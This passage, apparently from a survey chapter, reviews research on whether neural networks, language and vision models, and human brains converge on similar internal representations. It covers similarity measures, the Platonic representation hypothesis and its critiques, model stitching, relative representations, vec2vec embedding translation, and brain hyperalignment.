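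Noise in training is the cause in Ziyin and Chuang's proof. Stochastic gradient descent (SGD) corrects the weights after one example or a small batch, so successive corrections differ. To a first approximation, training with step size η then minimises

average error + η × average squared size of the corrections

Stretching a hidden direction leaves the outputs unchanged if the next layer's weights shrink to compensate, but it makes SGD's corrections to the weights larger in one of the two layers and smaller in the other. One amount of stretching minimizes the total size of these corrections, so SGD selects a particular geometry from the many with the same error.

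The proof covers networks with several linear layers between two fixed, invertible linear maps. Their inputs may be different invertible linear transformations of the same data, and their depths and widths may differ. If both networks reach the lowest possible value in the limit of small steps, every layer of one has the same similarity matrix as every layer of the other, apart from overall scale. The proof also requires that the layers are wide enough for the task and that the correct outputs follow a linear rule plus noise independent of the input.

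Ziyin and Chuang list several ways this agreement can break. Training may stop at a poorer solution, the two datasets may contain different features, or the ideal solution may be too unstable for SGD to reach. Weight decay, a common penalty on large weights, also breaks it. Saxe and colleagues' result can still hold because their networks receive the same inputs. Braun and colleagues' formulas show that the similarity matrix for the smallest weights depends partly on the inputs, so transforming one network's inputs can change its matrix.

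*Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure* objects that the linear setting is probably too simple to explain practical models, since the theorem makes all layers alike and gives depth no role. But in the image networks of Kornblith and colleagues, layers differed enough for CKA to match them by depth. Ziyin and Chuang have therefore proved that training noise can be enough to produce agreement, but not that it is the main cause in large models. Researchers could test their theory's unusual prediction that recoding the correct outputs should disrupt the agreement, even though recoding the inputs does not.

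## Whether large models converge as they improve

Most of the results so far concern networks that learn the same task from the same kind of data. Large models often differ in both, since some learn only from images and others only from text. Huh, Cheung and colleagues (2024) proposed in *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* that networks that differ in training objective, data and modality (the kind of data, such as images or text) nevertheless "are converging to a shared statistical model of reality in their representation spaces".

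The Platonic representation hypothesis is named after Plato's cave, whose prisoners see only the shadows of real things. On this view, a photograph and its caption are like two shadows of one scene, and a good model of either has to capture regularities of the scene itself. Larger models with more varied training should capture more of these regularities and so have less room to differ. Nearly all the tests measure whether models' representations become more similar as the models improve. It is much harder to test whether the models are converging on reality or on something else they have in common.

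### The evidence of 2024

Huh and colleagues first compared 78 vision models by their nearest-neighbour overlap, using the ten nearest neighbours of each of 1,000 photographs of places. They also tested each model on 19 classification tasks. Models that did well on more tasks had more neighbours in common. However, 61 of the models were convolutional networks (an older design for images), most of them trained on dozens of different image collections, some synthetic. The other 17 were vision transformers. These were probably the most competent models, so their shared design could explain part of the trend.

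The more striking comparison, between images and text, covered language models from three families (BLOOM, OpenLLaMA and LLaMA) and vision transformers with five kinds of training. Some vision transformers learned to name objects, and others learned to fill in hidden parts of an image (MAE), give similar patterns to altered versions of the same image (DINOv2), or match images with captions (CLIP). The fifth kind was CLIP with further training in naming objects.

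A language model of this kind cannot process images, so Huh and colleagues used 1,024 pictures from Wikipedia with their captions. They gave each picture to the vision model and its caption to the language model, and treated the two as the same input. They averaged the language model's patterns over all tokens in each caption. They then calculated the overlap between each vision layer and each language layer, and kept the highest score.

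Language models that were better at predicting text shared more neighbours with the vision models, and better vision models also scored higher. The highest score was about 0.16, meaning that the two models shared about 1.6 of an input's ten neighbours, compared with 0.1 by chance. Huh and colleagues left open whether this is strong agreement obscured by noise or weak agreement with major differences still to explain. CLIP models scored higher than the rest, as expected since they learn from captions, and further training in naming objects lowered their scores.

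CKA showed only a very weak trend towards convergence as models improved, even among models of one modality. Huh and colleagues preferred neighbour overlap because the exact similarity between unrelated things, such as an orange and Bill Gates, may not matter. *Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure* treats the discrepancy as a weakness of the evidence, because the link between performance and similarity appears with only one score.

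In a smaller study of colour, Huh and colleagues derived one arrangement of colours from how often colours appear near each other in photographs, and others from language models trained only on text. All of them resembled the arrangement in human perception. This fits the idea that images and text share statistics, but colour is an unusually simple case because three dimensions are enough to describe it.

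### How size inflates similarity scores

A larger model can score as more similar to another model without having more in common with it. Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026) identified two reasons for this in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*.

Wider layers can make models look more similar, because CKA is inflated when there are too few inputs relative to the number of units. With 1,024 inputs, random patterns in a vision layer of 768 units and a language layer of 1,024 units have an expected CKA of about 0.46. If the language layer has 8,192 units, as in the largest LLaMA model tested, the expected CKA is about 0.62. The effect on real patterns is smaller but still raises the scores of wide models. Neighbour overlap avoids this problem because its chance level doesn't depend on layer width. For k neighbours and n inputs, that level is k/(n − 1), or 10/1,023 here.

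The other reason is that deeper models have more pairs of layers to compare, and reporting only the best pair favours scores that are high by chance. Two models with ten layers each have 100 pairs. If chance scores are independent and follow a bell curve, the highest of 100 is about 2.5 standard deviations above their average, and the highest of 1,000 about 3.2. Neighbouring layers are similar to each other, which reduces this effect but doesn't remove it. The effect applies to every score, including neighbour overlap.

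Gröger and colleagues corrected for both by shuffling the inputs:

1. Calculate the score for every pair of layers and keep the highest, s.
2. Give each picture a random caption from the same collection, using the same shuffle in every layer, and find the highest score again.
3. Repeat this several hundred times and find the threshold t that only about 5% of the scores exceed.
4. Report (s − t)/(1 − t), or zero if s is below t.

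Shuffling removes only the match between pictures and captions. It leaves every distance within each model unchanged, so the shuffled scores still include any effect of width and the choice of layers. The correction leaves a perfect score of 1 unchanged, but if the threshold is 0.60, it lowers a best CKA of 0.70 to 0.25.

They applied this to 204 pairs of vision and language models, using the same 1,024 pictures and captions. The table gives the correlation between a pair's score and the language model's performance rank.

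| Score | Before correction | After correction |
|---|---|---|
| Linear CKA | 0.86 | 0.45 |
| Procrustes | 0.89 | 0.39 |
| Neighbour overlap | about 0.85 | about 0.85 |

A version of CKA that counts only very short distances showed no agreement after correction, so the models seem to share neighbours but not the distances to them. Gröger and colleagues therefore proposed an "Aristotelian" hypothesis, that networks are converging on shared local neighbourhoods. This hypothesis is weaker because models with the same relative geometry must have the same neighbours, but not the reverse. Neighbour overlap also rose with language-model size in a comparison with video models, though only for the two largest video models.

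A correlation of 0.45 is still a trend, though a weaker one. Agreement can also be high without a trend. In *Back into Plato's Cave*, Koepke, Zverev and colleagues (2026) applied the same kind of correction to the same pictures with more detailed captions, and still found a CKA of 0.66 to 0.82 between language models and DINOv2.

The corrected score shows that two models have something in common, but not how detailed the similarity is. If both models group animals with animals and buildings with buildings but share nothing finer, shuffling destroys that similarity too, so all of it counts as similarity beyond chance.

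### Which patterns are linked, and how long the links are

*What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (You, Jang and colleagues, September 2026) argues that neighbour overlap and CKA differ in two ways at once. Neighbour overlap is local and depends only on which inputs are neighbours, whereas CKA is global and depends on numerical similarities. Either difference could explain why one trend survived the correction and the other mostly did not.

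To separate them, You and colleagues used a global score that ignores the size of the distances. They linked the two closest patterns in a model, then the next closest, and so on, skipping any pair already connected through other links. The links form a minimum spanning tree, which joins all the patterns. They are also the mergers in a cluster tree that measures the distance between groups by their two nearest members. For the five colour samples from the start, the links are red A to red B (0.14), blue A to blue B (0.17), purple to blue B (0.36) and purple to red B (0.59). A spanning tree for 1,024 inputs has 1,023 links, and the score is the share of links that two models have in common.

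They then brought distances back in stages by giving each shared link a weight:

weight = exp(−|log(d/e)|/τ)

Here d and e are the link's lengths in the two models, after each model's distances are scaled to a common range, and τ sets the tolerance. If the lengths differ by 10%, the weight is 0.91 for τ = 1, 0.39 for τ = 0.1 and less than 0.0001 for τ = 0.01. Shared neighbours are weighted in the same way. The table shows how much of the average corrected score remained across the 204 pairs of models.

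| Tolerance τ | Local: shared neighbours | Global: shared skeleton |
|---|---|---|
| Distances ignored | 100% | 100% |
| 1 | 85.6% | 83.0% |
| 0.1 | 39.2% | 34.9% |
| 0.01 | 5.8% | 5.5% |

Scores have to fall as the tolerance shrinks, so the trend with model size is more informative than the decline itself. When distances were ignored, both scores exceeded chance for all 204 pairs and generally rose with model size. As the tolerance shrank, this rise flattened both locally and globally. The local and global results differed mainly at very small tolerances. At τ = 0.0001, 89.7% of the pairs still exceeded chance for neighbours, but only 40.2% did for the skeleton. Models of video and text followed the same pattern.

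This revises the conclusion of Gröger and colleagues. Larger models increasingly share which inputs are next to each other, both within small neighbourhoods and along the chain of links that connects all the inputs. They share the lengths of those links much less.

The skeleton is less global than it sounds, though, because at least half of its links join nearest neighbours. It always includes each pattern's link to its nearest neighbour, and one link can be the nearest-neighbour link for at most two patterns. In the colour example, three of the four links join nearest neighbours. This may largely explain why the local and global scores had a rank correlation of 0.97 across the 204 pairs. A shared skeleton also doesn't guarantee a shared arrangement of clusters. If purple moved across the gap until it was closer to the reds than to the blues, all four links could stay the same.

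### Larger and denser collections

All these results rest largely on the same 1,024 pictures. Ten neighbours are about 1% of such a small collection, so two models can agree on a neighbour only because the collection contains nothing closer. Koepke and colleagues searched for neighbours of the same 1,024 pictures in much larger collections, using DINOv2 and a three-billion-parameter version of OpenLLaMA.

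| Collection searched | Overlap of ten nearest | Agreement on the single nearest |
|---|---|---|
| 1,024 pictures with captions | 0.135 | 0.058 |
| 15 million | 0.008 | 0.001 |

When they instead compared the nearest 1% of each collection, which is 150,000 neighbours out of 15 million, the overlap stayed about the same at every size.

Two models that agreed only on categories would produce this pattern. Suppose a collection has 100 equally large categories, and each model arranges the items within a category independently of the other. With 1,000 items, each category has ten members, so an item's ten nearest neighbours are nearly the same in both models. With a million items, each category has 10,000 members, and the two lists of ten overlap by about 0.1%. If the lists instead held the nearest 1% of items, they would cover the whole category at either collection size, so the overlap would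 not fall.

Collection size alone does not explain the fall in agreement between vision and language models. Two sizes of OpenLLaMA agreed on the single nearest caption about 60% of the time in collections of up to a million, and two sizes of DINOv2 agreed on the nearest picture 35% to 45% of the time. In a large collection, a vision model and a language model can each find a better neighbour that differs from the other's. For a picture of a car, the vision model's nearest neighbour may be another car in the same pose, while the language model's is a caption about the same make of car. Captions of around 500 words raised the agreement scores, but the scores still fell as the collection grew.

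Whether better language models agree more with DINOv2 also depends on how many neighbours are compared. Among a million pictures, better language models no longer shared clearly more of their ten nearest neighbours with DINOv2, but they shared more of the nearest 1%. Koepke and colleagues therefore interpret the local agreement found by Gröger and colleagues as agreement on broad categories. The same doubt applies to the results of You and colleagues, because their tests with pictures used the same small collection.

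Newer language models also weaken the original trend. Koepke and colleagues repeated the 2024 test with 55 language models, including recent ones. Similarity to the vision model DINOv2 levelled off among language models that did better on tests of science, general knowledge, arithmetic and logic. The trend partly continued when they measured performance by text prediction or common sense. The levelling off appeared with all four sizes of DINOv2, but they kept the vision models fixed, and stronger ones might allow greater similarity.

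A real picture can have many captions, and one caption can fit many pictures. When Koepke and colleagues added alternative captions or pictures, the overlap fell, because a picture's nearest neighbour was now often another picture for the same caption. They treat this as a flaw in the measure.

### Clusters, neighbours and distances

A model can keep every cluster intact while rearranging the items inside it. It can also keep every item's neighbours the same while changing the distances, for example by widening the gaps between clusters. Koepke and colleagues measured some of these levels separately on ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 classes, with a 500-word caption for each. The table combines these measurements with their neighbour results. The first and last rows are rank correlations between two models' distances.

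| What is compared | Vision with language model | Two models of one kind |
|---|---|---|
| Clusters: distances between class prototypes | 0.79 | at least 0.94 (vision) |
| Neighbours: the single nearest in the largest collection tested | 0.001 | at least 0.35 |
| Distances: all pairs of pictures | about 0.55 | 0.82 to 0.95 (vision) |

Vision and language models therefore agree fairly well on which classes are alike, moderately on the full set of distances, and hardly at all on the closest neighbour.

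The agreement on distances lies mostly in a few directions of activation space. The correlation was 0.75 when Koepke and colleagues kept only the three directions along which each model's patterns varied most, and 0.55 when they kept all directions. Two models of the same kind agreed about as well with the remaining directions as without them, so those directions are not just noise. The concentration of agreement in a few directions also explains why CKA, which depends mainly on the directions with the most variation, reached 83% to 92% of the level between two vision models, while the rank correlation of distances reached only 51% to 58%.

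Koepke and colleagues slightly overstate the difference when they conclude that vision and language models share coarse structure but not fine structure. Among pictures of a single class, the rank correlation between a vision model and a language model reached 77% to 85% of the level between two vision models, so the two share some of the arrangement within a class.

### Directions between concepts

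Shang, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Displacement Geometry Captures Platonic Shared Reality Across Models and Modalities*, looked for agreement between models in directions instead of distances. Two maps of a city may place the museum at different positions on the page, but both should show it in the same direction from the station. The equivalent in a model is the displacement from one activation pattern to another, such as from the prototype for cats to the prototype for dogs.

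One study compared 25 vision models and 19 language models. For each pair of models, it reduced both activation spaces to the same number of dimensions and stretched each so that its patterns varied equally in all directions. It then used some of the inputs to find the rotation that best aligned the two spaces, and measured the cosine between the two models' displacements on the rest.

| Models compared | Between individual inputs | Between concept prototypes |
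|---|---|---|
| Two vision models | 0.45 | 0.73 |
| Two language models | 0.73 | 0.91 |
| Vision with language model | 0.31 | 0.49 |

The cosine was near zero for untrained networks. Prototypes did better than individual inputs in every row, as they did in Mehrer and colleagues' image networks.

Shang and colleagues emphasise that displacements agree better between models than positions do, with cosines between concept prototypes of only 0.41, 0.36 and 0.25 for positions. This may be largely because displacements exclude each model's average pattern, which cancels out when they are calculated. The comparison of positions included that average, and the rotation does not line it up. Once each model's average is subtracted from its positions, the dot product between two models' displacements, averaged over all pairs of inputs, is about twice the dot product between their positions.

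The results are consistent with the weaker agreement on distances. If all displacements pointed in exactly the same directions, the two sets of patterns would have the same shape and all relative distances would match, but a cosine of 0.49 is an angle of about 61 degrees, far from exact alignment. Equalising the variation also changes the distances before the comparison. Still, the study shows that a single rotation, with no further fitting, recovers a substantial shared arrangement of concepts. Shang and colleagues did not test neighbour overlap or CKA on the same models, and they did not include the largest current systems.

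Further training on one task can undo some of this agreement. After ten passes of training CLIP to classify ImageNet pictures, the displacements in its deep layers had a cosine of only 0.72 with those in the original CLIP. CLIP's neighbour overlap with language models also fell after it was trained to name objects.

### What shared architecture, data and inputs could explain

Nearly all the models in the comparisons of images and text are transformers. Untrained networks give a near-zero result, so a shared architecture alone isn't enough to align their displacements, but it could still lead training towards similar solutions.

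Tests on world models, which predict how an environment will change after an action, offer some evidence of this. In *Platonic Representation Hypothesis on World Models*, Li, Ma and colleagues (2026) trained such models on five simulated tasks, including navigating a maze and handling a rope. Every model used the same kind of transformer as its predictor, but the predictors took their visual input from different vision models, whose weights stayed fixed. Li and colleagues then measured each predictor's neighbour overlap with a reference predictor that used the smallest DINOv2.

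Over ten passes through the training data, predictors that used two other vision transformers, SigLIP and MAE, became more similar to the reference on most tasks. The predictor that used ResNet, a convolutional network, stayed the least similar throughout. Poor performance doesn't fully explain this, because the ResNet predictor succeeded in 76% of maze trials, while the predictors that used larger DINOv2 models succeeded in 72% to 74% and were the most similar to the reference.

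Overlap between the predictors was usually lower after one pass of training than overlap between their vision models, and then often rose again by the tenth pass. The predictors' similarity therefore did not simply come from their vision models. Overlap did not keep rising steadily when training continued to 50 passes. Because all the predictors had the same design, the experiment can't separate the effect of a shared task from that of a shared predictor architecture. It also included only one convolutional network, so the role of the vision model's architecture remains uncertain.

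An obvious explanation for the agreement between language models is that they learn from overlapping collections of internet text. The training data of a vision model and a language model are connected less directly. People choose what to photograph and what to write about, and they sort the world into much the same categories in both. Koepke and colleagues think overlapping internet data are enough to expect agreement on broad categories. If so, the models may be converging on only the part of the world that people record.

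Vision models don't seem to need training on captions to resemble language models. In the study of displacements, the cosine with a Llama model was 0.306 for a vision model trained only on images and 0.311 for a CLIP model of similar size. This rules out direct pairing of pictures with text as the main cause of the resemblance, but human choices about what to picture and how to frame it could still contribute indirectly. Models trained on recordings that people did not select or frame would be a better test.

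Differences in the kind of data also limit how far two models can converge. Huh and colleagues acknowledge that a sentence like "I believe in the freedom of speech" is hard to depict in an image, and that no model can represent information it never receives. They found that more detailed captions brought language models closer to vision models. Koepke and colleagues confirmed this, but in their tests the gain levelled off at captions of 100 to 250 words, when agreement was still well below that between two vision models. Missing detail in the captions therefore explains only part of the gap.

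The same models can also seem to have converged much more or much less depending on which test inputs a researcher uses. *Modulating Cross-Modal Convergence with Single-Stimulus, Intra-Modal Dispersion* (2026) ranks pictures by how much vision models disagree about them. On the pictures with the least disagreement, the similarity between vision and language models was up to twice as high as on randomly chosen pictures or on those with the most disagreement.

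## Moving information between networks and matching them without labels

If two networks share structure, feeding one network's activation patterns into the other should produce sensible answers. Two networks can pass this test yet have a low similarity score, or fail it despite a high one, because transfer depends only on the differences that the receiving layers respond to.

### Joining the halves of two networks

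Feeding one network's patterns directly into another fails even if their relative geometry is identical. In the colour example, red A produces (0.9, 0.2, 0.1) in one network and (0.1, 0.9, 0.2) in a copy with reordered units. The first network's red unit has output weights of 4, −2 and −3, so it gets a total of −2 from the copy's pattern, and its activity is 0.12 instead of 0.95. The three activities have to be put back in order first.

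Model stitching, which Lenc and Vedaldi proposed in 2015, trains a simple map to do this. Bansal, Nakkiran and Barak (2021), in *Revisiting Model Stitching to Compare Neural Representations*, connected the lower layers of a network B to the upper layers of a network A:

output = A_upper(M · B_lower(x) + c)

All the original weights stay fixed. Training adjusts only the table M and the constants c to reduce the error on A's task. The stitching penalty is the error of the combined network minus A's own error.

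Bansal and colleagues stitched together image networks trained from different starting weights, and accuracy fell by at most about 3 percentage points wherever they made the join. It fell by at most 5 points when they joined networks trained on labelled photographs to networks that had learned all but their last layer without labels. In a smaller version of that second comparison, CKA ranged from 0.35 to 0.9 depending on the layer, but accuracy never fell by more than 3 points.

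Two layers can have a low CKA and still a small stitching penalty because CKA includes activity that the upper layers don't use. Adding 1,000 units with random activity to one layer would lower CKA, but a stitching map could give those units a weight of zero.

Unlike a symmetrical score such as CKA, stitching can also show which of two networks has the more useful patterns. Lower layers trained on 25,000 pictures improved a network trained on 10,000, and layers from a wide network improved a narrow one but not the reverse.

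Shared labels explain some of the agreement between networks, but not all of it. Bansal and colleagues trained a network only to separate animals from objects, then joined its lower layers to the upper layers of a network trained to distinguish ten classes. Up to about half the depth, these lower layers worked as well as the second network's own. So did layers from a network trained with half its labels replaced at random.

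*Transferring Linear Features Across Language Models With Model Stitching* (2025) trains two such maps between the residual streams of two language models, one in each direction. The maps can transfer probes, which are simple classifiers that read information from a pattern, and steering vectors, which researchers add to a pattern to change the model's behaviour. Shang and colleagues argue that a linear alignment transfers the meanings that models share but not their specialised abilities, such as one vision model's sensitivity to fine detail.

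### How a trained map can succeed for the wrong reason

A map trained to give good answers may not reproduce the patterns that the receiving layers normally get. For a red sample, any pattern that gives the red output unit a high total will work. A map could therefore send every red sample to (3, 0, 0), which gives a total of 12, even though an S-shaped unit's activity cannot exceed 1.

Hernandez, Dangovski and colleagues (2023) suspected something like this in *Model Stitching* when they joined layers at very different depths. Accuracy could be high even if the sending layer came much later in its network than the receiving layer did in its own.

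Balogh and Jelasity (2024), in *How not to Stitch Representations to Measure Similarity*, tested whether stitching could identify a layer. Within one network, every layer should be most similar to itself. Between networks with different starting weights, each layer should be most similar to the layer at the same depth, a test taken from Kornblith and colleagues. They compared ordinary stitching with direct matching, which fits the map to reproduce the receiver's own patterns and ignores the task. The table shows how often each method picked the right layer in ten convolutional networks.

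| Method | Same network | Different networks |
|---|---|---|
| Stitching trained on the task | 64% | 35% |
| Direct matching, scored by accuracy | 100% | 66% |
| Direct matching, scored by distance | 100% | 93% |
| CKA | 100% | 96% |

In vision transformers, task-trained stitching picked the right layer only 24% of the time within a network and 10% between networks, though all methods struggled between networks. Task training must have caused the within-network failures, because it always started from the direct-matching solution, which passes the within-network test. Balogh and Jelasity showed that task-trained stitching tends to produce patterns far outside the receiving network's normal range.

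Smith, Mannering and Marcu (2025), in *Functional Alignment Can Mislead*, successfully stitched networks trained on other tasks and other kinds of data into image classifiers. Even clustered random noise worked. This is possible if each class has its own tight cluster, because a linear map with added constants can move ten cluster centres to any ten positions, as long as the centres span nine dimensions. The upper layers then receive a suitable pattern for every class, whatever the clusters' original arrangement.

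A small penalty near the output may therefore show only that both networks separate the classes. Bansal and colleagues found large penalties when they stitched in an untrained network, especially at later layers, but this control does not rule out that explanation, because an untrained network has no class clusters. Their results for early layers are better evidence that trained networks share more than class separation, because class clusters are still loose there.

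A high similarity score implies some compatibility. *Towards a Learning Theory of Representation Alignment* (2025) uses kernel alignment, the family of scores that includes CKA, to derive a limit on the error after stitching. The noise experiment shows that compatibility does not imply a high similarity score.

### Twenty-five BERT models

A more flexible map needs even more caution. Ren, Guo and colleagues (2023), in *All Roads Lead to Rome?*, aligned 25 BERT language models that differ only in their random seeds. They used invertible neural networks, which transform a pattern in steps that can each be undone. A step splits the pattern into two parts, u and v, and changes only v:

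(u, v) → (u, v × e^s(u) + t(u))

Here s and t are small trained networks. Since u stays the same, anyone who has the result can recalculate s(u) and t(u) to recover v.

Ren and colleagues propose that two models are perfectly similar if a smooth, invertible map links their patterns. This condition is weak because, if every sentence has its own pattern in both models, some invertible map links the two sets however differently they are arranged. That map may stretch or squeeze distances almost arbitrarily. A map fitted to some sentences is evidence of similarity only if it also works on new ones.

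On sentences from a reasoning task, the distance left after alignment was about 0.02 in each of the first six layers and rose to over 0.06 in the last. Training the models further on the task doubled the maximum to 0.12. The image networks studied by Mehrer and colleagues also agreed most in early layers. But raw distance also depends on the size of a layer's activity values, so comparisons between layers are only approximate.

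Ren and colleagues also replaced one model's last hidden pattern with the translated pattern from another and measured the accuracy.

| Map | Does one sentence follow from another? | Is a film review positive? | Do two sentences mean the same? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear regression | 37% | 54% | 46% |
| Unrestricted neural network | 30% | 64% | 54% |
| Invertible neural network | 76% | 74% | 86% |
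| Random answers | 34% | 50% | 53% |

The unrestricted network came closest to the target patterns on all three tasks but transferred much worse than the invertible one. A small error can greatly impair transfer if it lies along the direction that separates the answers.

The invertible maps clearly preserved information that the receiving model could use, but it may not have been much, because each task has only two or three possible answers. After training on the task, the last layer probably sorts sentences largely by answer, so a map might succeed by matching two or three clusters. The results also varied greatly between pairs of models, with a standard deviation of 24 to 31 points for linear regression.

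### Describing inputs by their similarity to anchors

Moschella, Maiorca and colleagues (2022), in *Relative representations enable zero-shot latent space communication*, avoided training a map at all. They chose a fixed set of inputs as anchors and replaced each activation pattern x with its cosine similarities to the anchors' patterns:

r(x) = (cos(x, a₁), cos(x, a₂), …, cos(x, aₖ))

Suppose red A and blue A are the anchors in the colour network. Purple's pattern is (0.5, 0.2, 0.6). Its dot product with red A is 0.55, and the two patterns have lengths of about 0.81 and 0.93. The cosine is therefore 0.55/(0.81 × 0.93), or about 0.74 if the lengths are not rounded first. The cosines for the other samples are calculated in the same way.

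| Sample | Similarity to red A | Similarity to blue A |
|---|---|---|
| red B | 0.99 | 0.32 |
| purple | 0.74 | 0.85 |
| blue B | 0.38 | 0.99 |

In a second network that reorders the units and doubles every activity, purple's pattern is (1.2, 1.0, 0.4), but its relative representation is still (0.74, 0.85). A classifier trained on the first network's relative representations would therefore work on the second without adjustment.

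Rotating, mirroring or uniformly rescaling the space has no effect, but shifting it does. Adding 1 to every activity would change purple to (0.97, 0.98). Moschella and colleagues point out that networks commonly centre their patterns, which limits the problem. Using too few anchors also loses information, because two different patterns in a three-unit layer can form the same angles with both anchors.

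Moschella and colleagues first compared two sets of word vectors trained on different text, using 300 anchor words. Conversion raised the average cosine between a word's two vectors from 0.01 to 0.86. They then trained text classifiers on the patterns of one language model and applied them to those of another. The table gives F1 scores, which measure accuracy out of 100. The first column also uses relative representations.

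| Task | Same model | Other model, ordinary patterns | Other model, relative |
|---|---|---|---|
| Type of question | 88 | 21 | 76 |
| Topic of an encyclopedia entry | 97 | 7 | 80 |
| Star rating of a review, in detail | 49 | 19 | 33 |

Transfer even worked between languages. A classifier trained on English to separate good from bad reviews scored 90 on English, 83 on Spanish, 78 on French and 66 on Japanese. Each language had its own language model, and translated reviews served as anchors. With ordinary patterns, the classifier scored between 44 and 54 on the three other languages. Anchors from Wikipedia, unrelated to the reviews, worked nearly as well as translated reviews in most cases.

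No map was trained to get the right answers, so the objection to stitching largely doesn't apply to these results. Shared clusters could still improve the results, because an input always resembles the anchors in its own cluster. But the four language models had learned from general text, not from ratings, so shared training labels can't explain the transfer between languages.

Classifiers transferred between image networks much better when the categories were broad. With 20 broad categories, they scored 80 to 92 on their own network and 53 to 85 on another. With the 1,000 classes of ImageNet, they scored 73 to 82 on their own network and only 31 to 62 on another. The two tests also used different pictures, but the size of the drop suggests that the networks differ much more on fine distinctions.

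### Matching with no shared inputs

Relative representations need anchors that exist in both spaces, so *The Geometry of Meaning in Neural Manifolds* (2026) describes the method as depending on a known correspondence between the data. Finding that correspondence from the geometry alone is a harder test.

Suppose you have three unlabelled patterns, P, Q and R, from a second colour network. P and Q are 1.14 apart, Q and R 0.64, and P and R 0.51. In the first network, only red A and blue A are 1.14 apart, so R must be purple. Purple is 0.51 from blue A, so P is blue A and Q is red A, which is the only one of the six possible pairings that fits the distances.

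The matching works because the three distances differ. If five colour prototypes are all equally far apart, as after complete neural collapse, all 120 pairings fit equally well. If they form an evenly spaced ring, ten pairings still fit equally well. Near-symmetry can also cause errors, because small differences between networks can then make a wrong pairing fit best. Successful matching therefore shows that the two arrangements are similar and irregular enough to allow only one good fit.

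### vec2vec

Jha, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Harnessing the Universal Geometry of Embeddings*, did this with text embedding models, which turn a whole passage into a single vector. Their method, vec2vec, learns to translate one model's vectors into another's from two collections of a million passages each, with no passage in common. Training imposes three main conditions:

- A second network tries to tell translated vectors from genuine ones, and the translator learns to make this impossible.
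- Translating a vector into the other space and back should return the original.
- The dot products between vectors should survive translation.

The translator Jha and colleagues tested never found the right match when any one of these requirements was removed. Even together, they can't identify the right match if the vectors are arranged symmetrically, because turning a ring of five prototypes by one position still satisfies them all. The method's success therefore implies that the geometry of these text vectors is irregular.

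To test the translations, Jha and colleagues found the real vector in the target space nearest to each translated vector and checked whether it came from the same text. The table covers pairs of models built on different base models.

| Test | Candidates | Right text nearest |
|---|---|---|
| Texts like those in training | 8,192 | 82% to 100% |
| Tweets | 800 | 53% to 100% |
| Medical records | 8,192 | 1% to 60% |
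| Translation to or from CLIP | 8,192 | 0% to 72% |

Without translation, the success rate for such pairs was practically zero. But three of the models are built on BERT, and their vectors matched 99% to 100% of the time even without translation, probably because the models started from the same weights. So only the pairs with different base models are a real test of vec2vec.

A translated vector can be matched to the right text even when the translation is imperfect. On texts like those in training, the average cosine between a translated vector and its target ranged from 0.74 to 0.92, and 0.74 is an angle of about 42 degrees. A language model judged that texts reconstructed from the translated vectors still revealed something about up to 80% of a sample of 50 emails, even though the reconstruction was done without access to the model that produced the original vectors.

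The method is also unreliable. For unrelated models, only 3 of 15 training runs reached 80% accuracy in the time allowed, and Jha and colleagues reported the best of several runs. For one pair of models, reducing one of the two collections from a million vectors to 50,000 cut accuracy from 92% to 81%, and reducing it to 10,000 cut accuracy to 1%. The successful translations support a stronger version of the Platonic representation hypothesis for text models, but the poor results for medical records and CLIP suggest that translation depends on similar texts and training.

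A follow-up, *mini-vec2vec* (2025), replaces the neural translator with linear transformations. It groups each model's vectors into clusters, then matches cluster centres across models by comparing how similar each centre is to the others in its own model. It uses these matches to estimate which individual vectors correspond and fits a linear transformation to the resulting pairs. It then repeats the pairing and fitting to improve the transformation.

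### Matching people's brains

Brains pose the same problem, because no two people's neurons correspond one to one. Functional MRI measures activity indirectly, through blood flow, in thousands of small volumes called voxels. In 2011, Haxby and colleagues introduced hyperalignment, which uses people's responses to the same film to rotate their voxel patterns into a common space. A classifier trained on other people's responses could then identify what a person was looking at about as well as one trained on that person's own responses.

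In *Platonic Representations in the Human Brain*, Marcos-Manchón, Jha and Fuentemilla (2026) used scans of eight people looking at photographs instead of a shared film. Each person saw up to 10,000 photographs, most of which no one else in the study saw. For each person, they trained a separate encoder to turn the voxel patterns into shorter vectors that stayed similar when the person saw the same photograph again. They then applied the steps of mini-vec2vec to find a rotation between the vectors of each pair of people.

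The test used 515 photographs that all eight people had seen but that were not used in training. For each photograph, the test involved rotating one person's vector into another person's space and looking for the nearest match.

| Alignment | Right photograph nearest |
|---|---|
| None, simplified voxel patterns | 0.7% |
| Through a vision model | 44% to 48% |
| Rotation, no shared photographs | 78% |
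| The same, fitted jointly to all eight people | 82% |
| Rotation, shared photographs | 88% |

With shared photographs, the best flexible linear map did no better than a rotation (89% against 88%). This suggests that the differences a linear map can correct between these people are mostly differences in orientation. But the correlation between two people's distances averaged only 0.63. Going through a vision model gave higher correlations, up to 0.73, even though it found the right photograph less often. As with vec2vec, recognising individual inputs doesn't require the same relative geometry.

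The result also held for the original voxels. A decoder trained on one person predicted that person's voxel responses from another person's aligned vectors with an average correlation of 0.35, compared with 0.43 from the person's own vectors. However, all eight encoders had the same design and training objective, which may have made the vectors more alike than the brains are. Marcos-Manchón and colleagues acknowledge that they have not separated this effect from the brains' own similarity.

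Two brains can share enough structure to be matched and still differ in stable ways after alignment. In *High-dimensional structure underlying individual differences in naturalistic visual experience*, Han and Bonner (2025) aligned the brain responses of 43 people who watched four films, then measured how similar each pair of people was along successive dimensions of the shared space, from the strongest to much weaker ones. Pairs who were similar during one film tended to be similar during others, even beyond the hundredth dimension. People with more similar responses also described the films more similarly afterwards.

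### Matching colour judgements

In a study published in 2025, Kawakita and colleagues used unsupervised matching to compare colour experience between groups of people. Participants judged how similar pairs of colours looked, from a set of 93. The researchers then used an algorithm to match one group's table of similarities to another's, without telling it which entries belonged to the same colour. The algorithm matched colours correctly between groups with typical colour vision, but it could not match their tables to the one from people with atypical colour vision.

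The successful matches bear on the old question of whether one person's red might look like another's green. If swapping red and green left every similarity unchanged, the algorithm could not distinguish the correct pairing from the swapped one. It found the correct pairing, so the swap does change some of the similarities in typical colour judgements, at least for group averages.

A match between two groups' colour similarities still cannot show that their experiences are the same, for much the same reason that relative geometry alone could not determine what a colour network's patterns mean. The failed match shows that the two groups' similarities differ too much for the method to pair them, but it does not show which colours look different or how.

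## Variation over time: training, conversations and drift in brains

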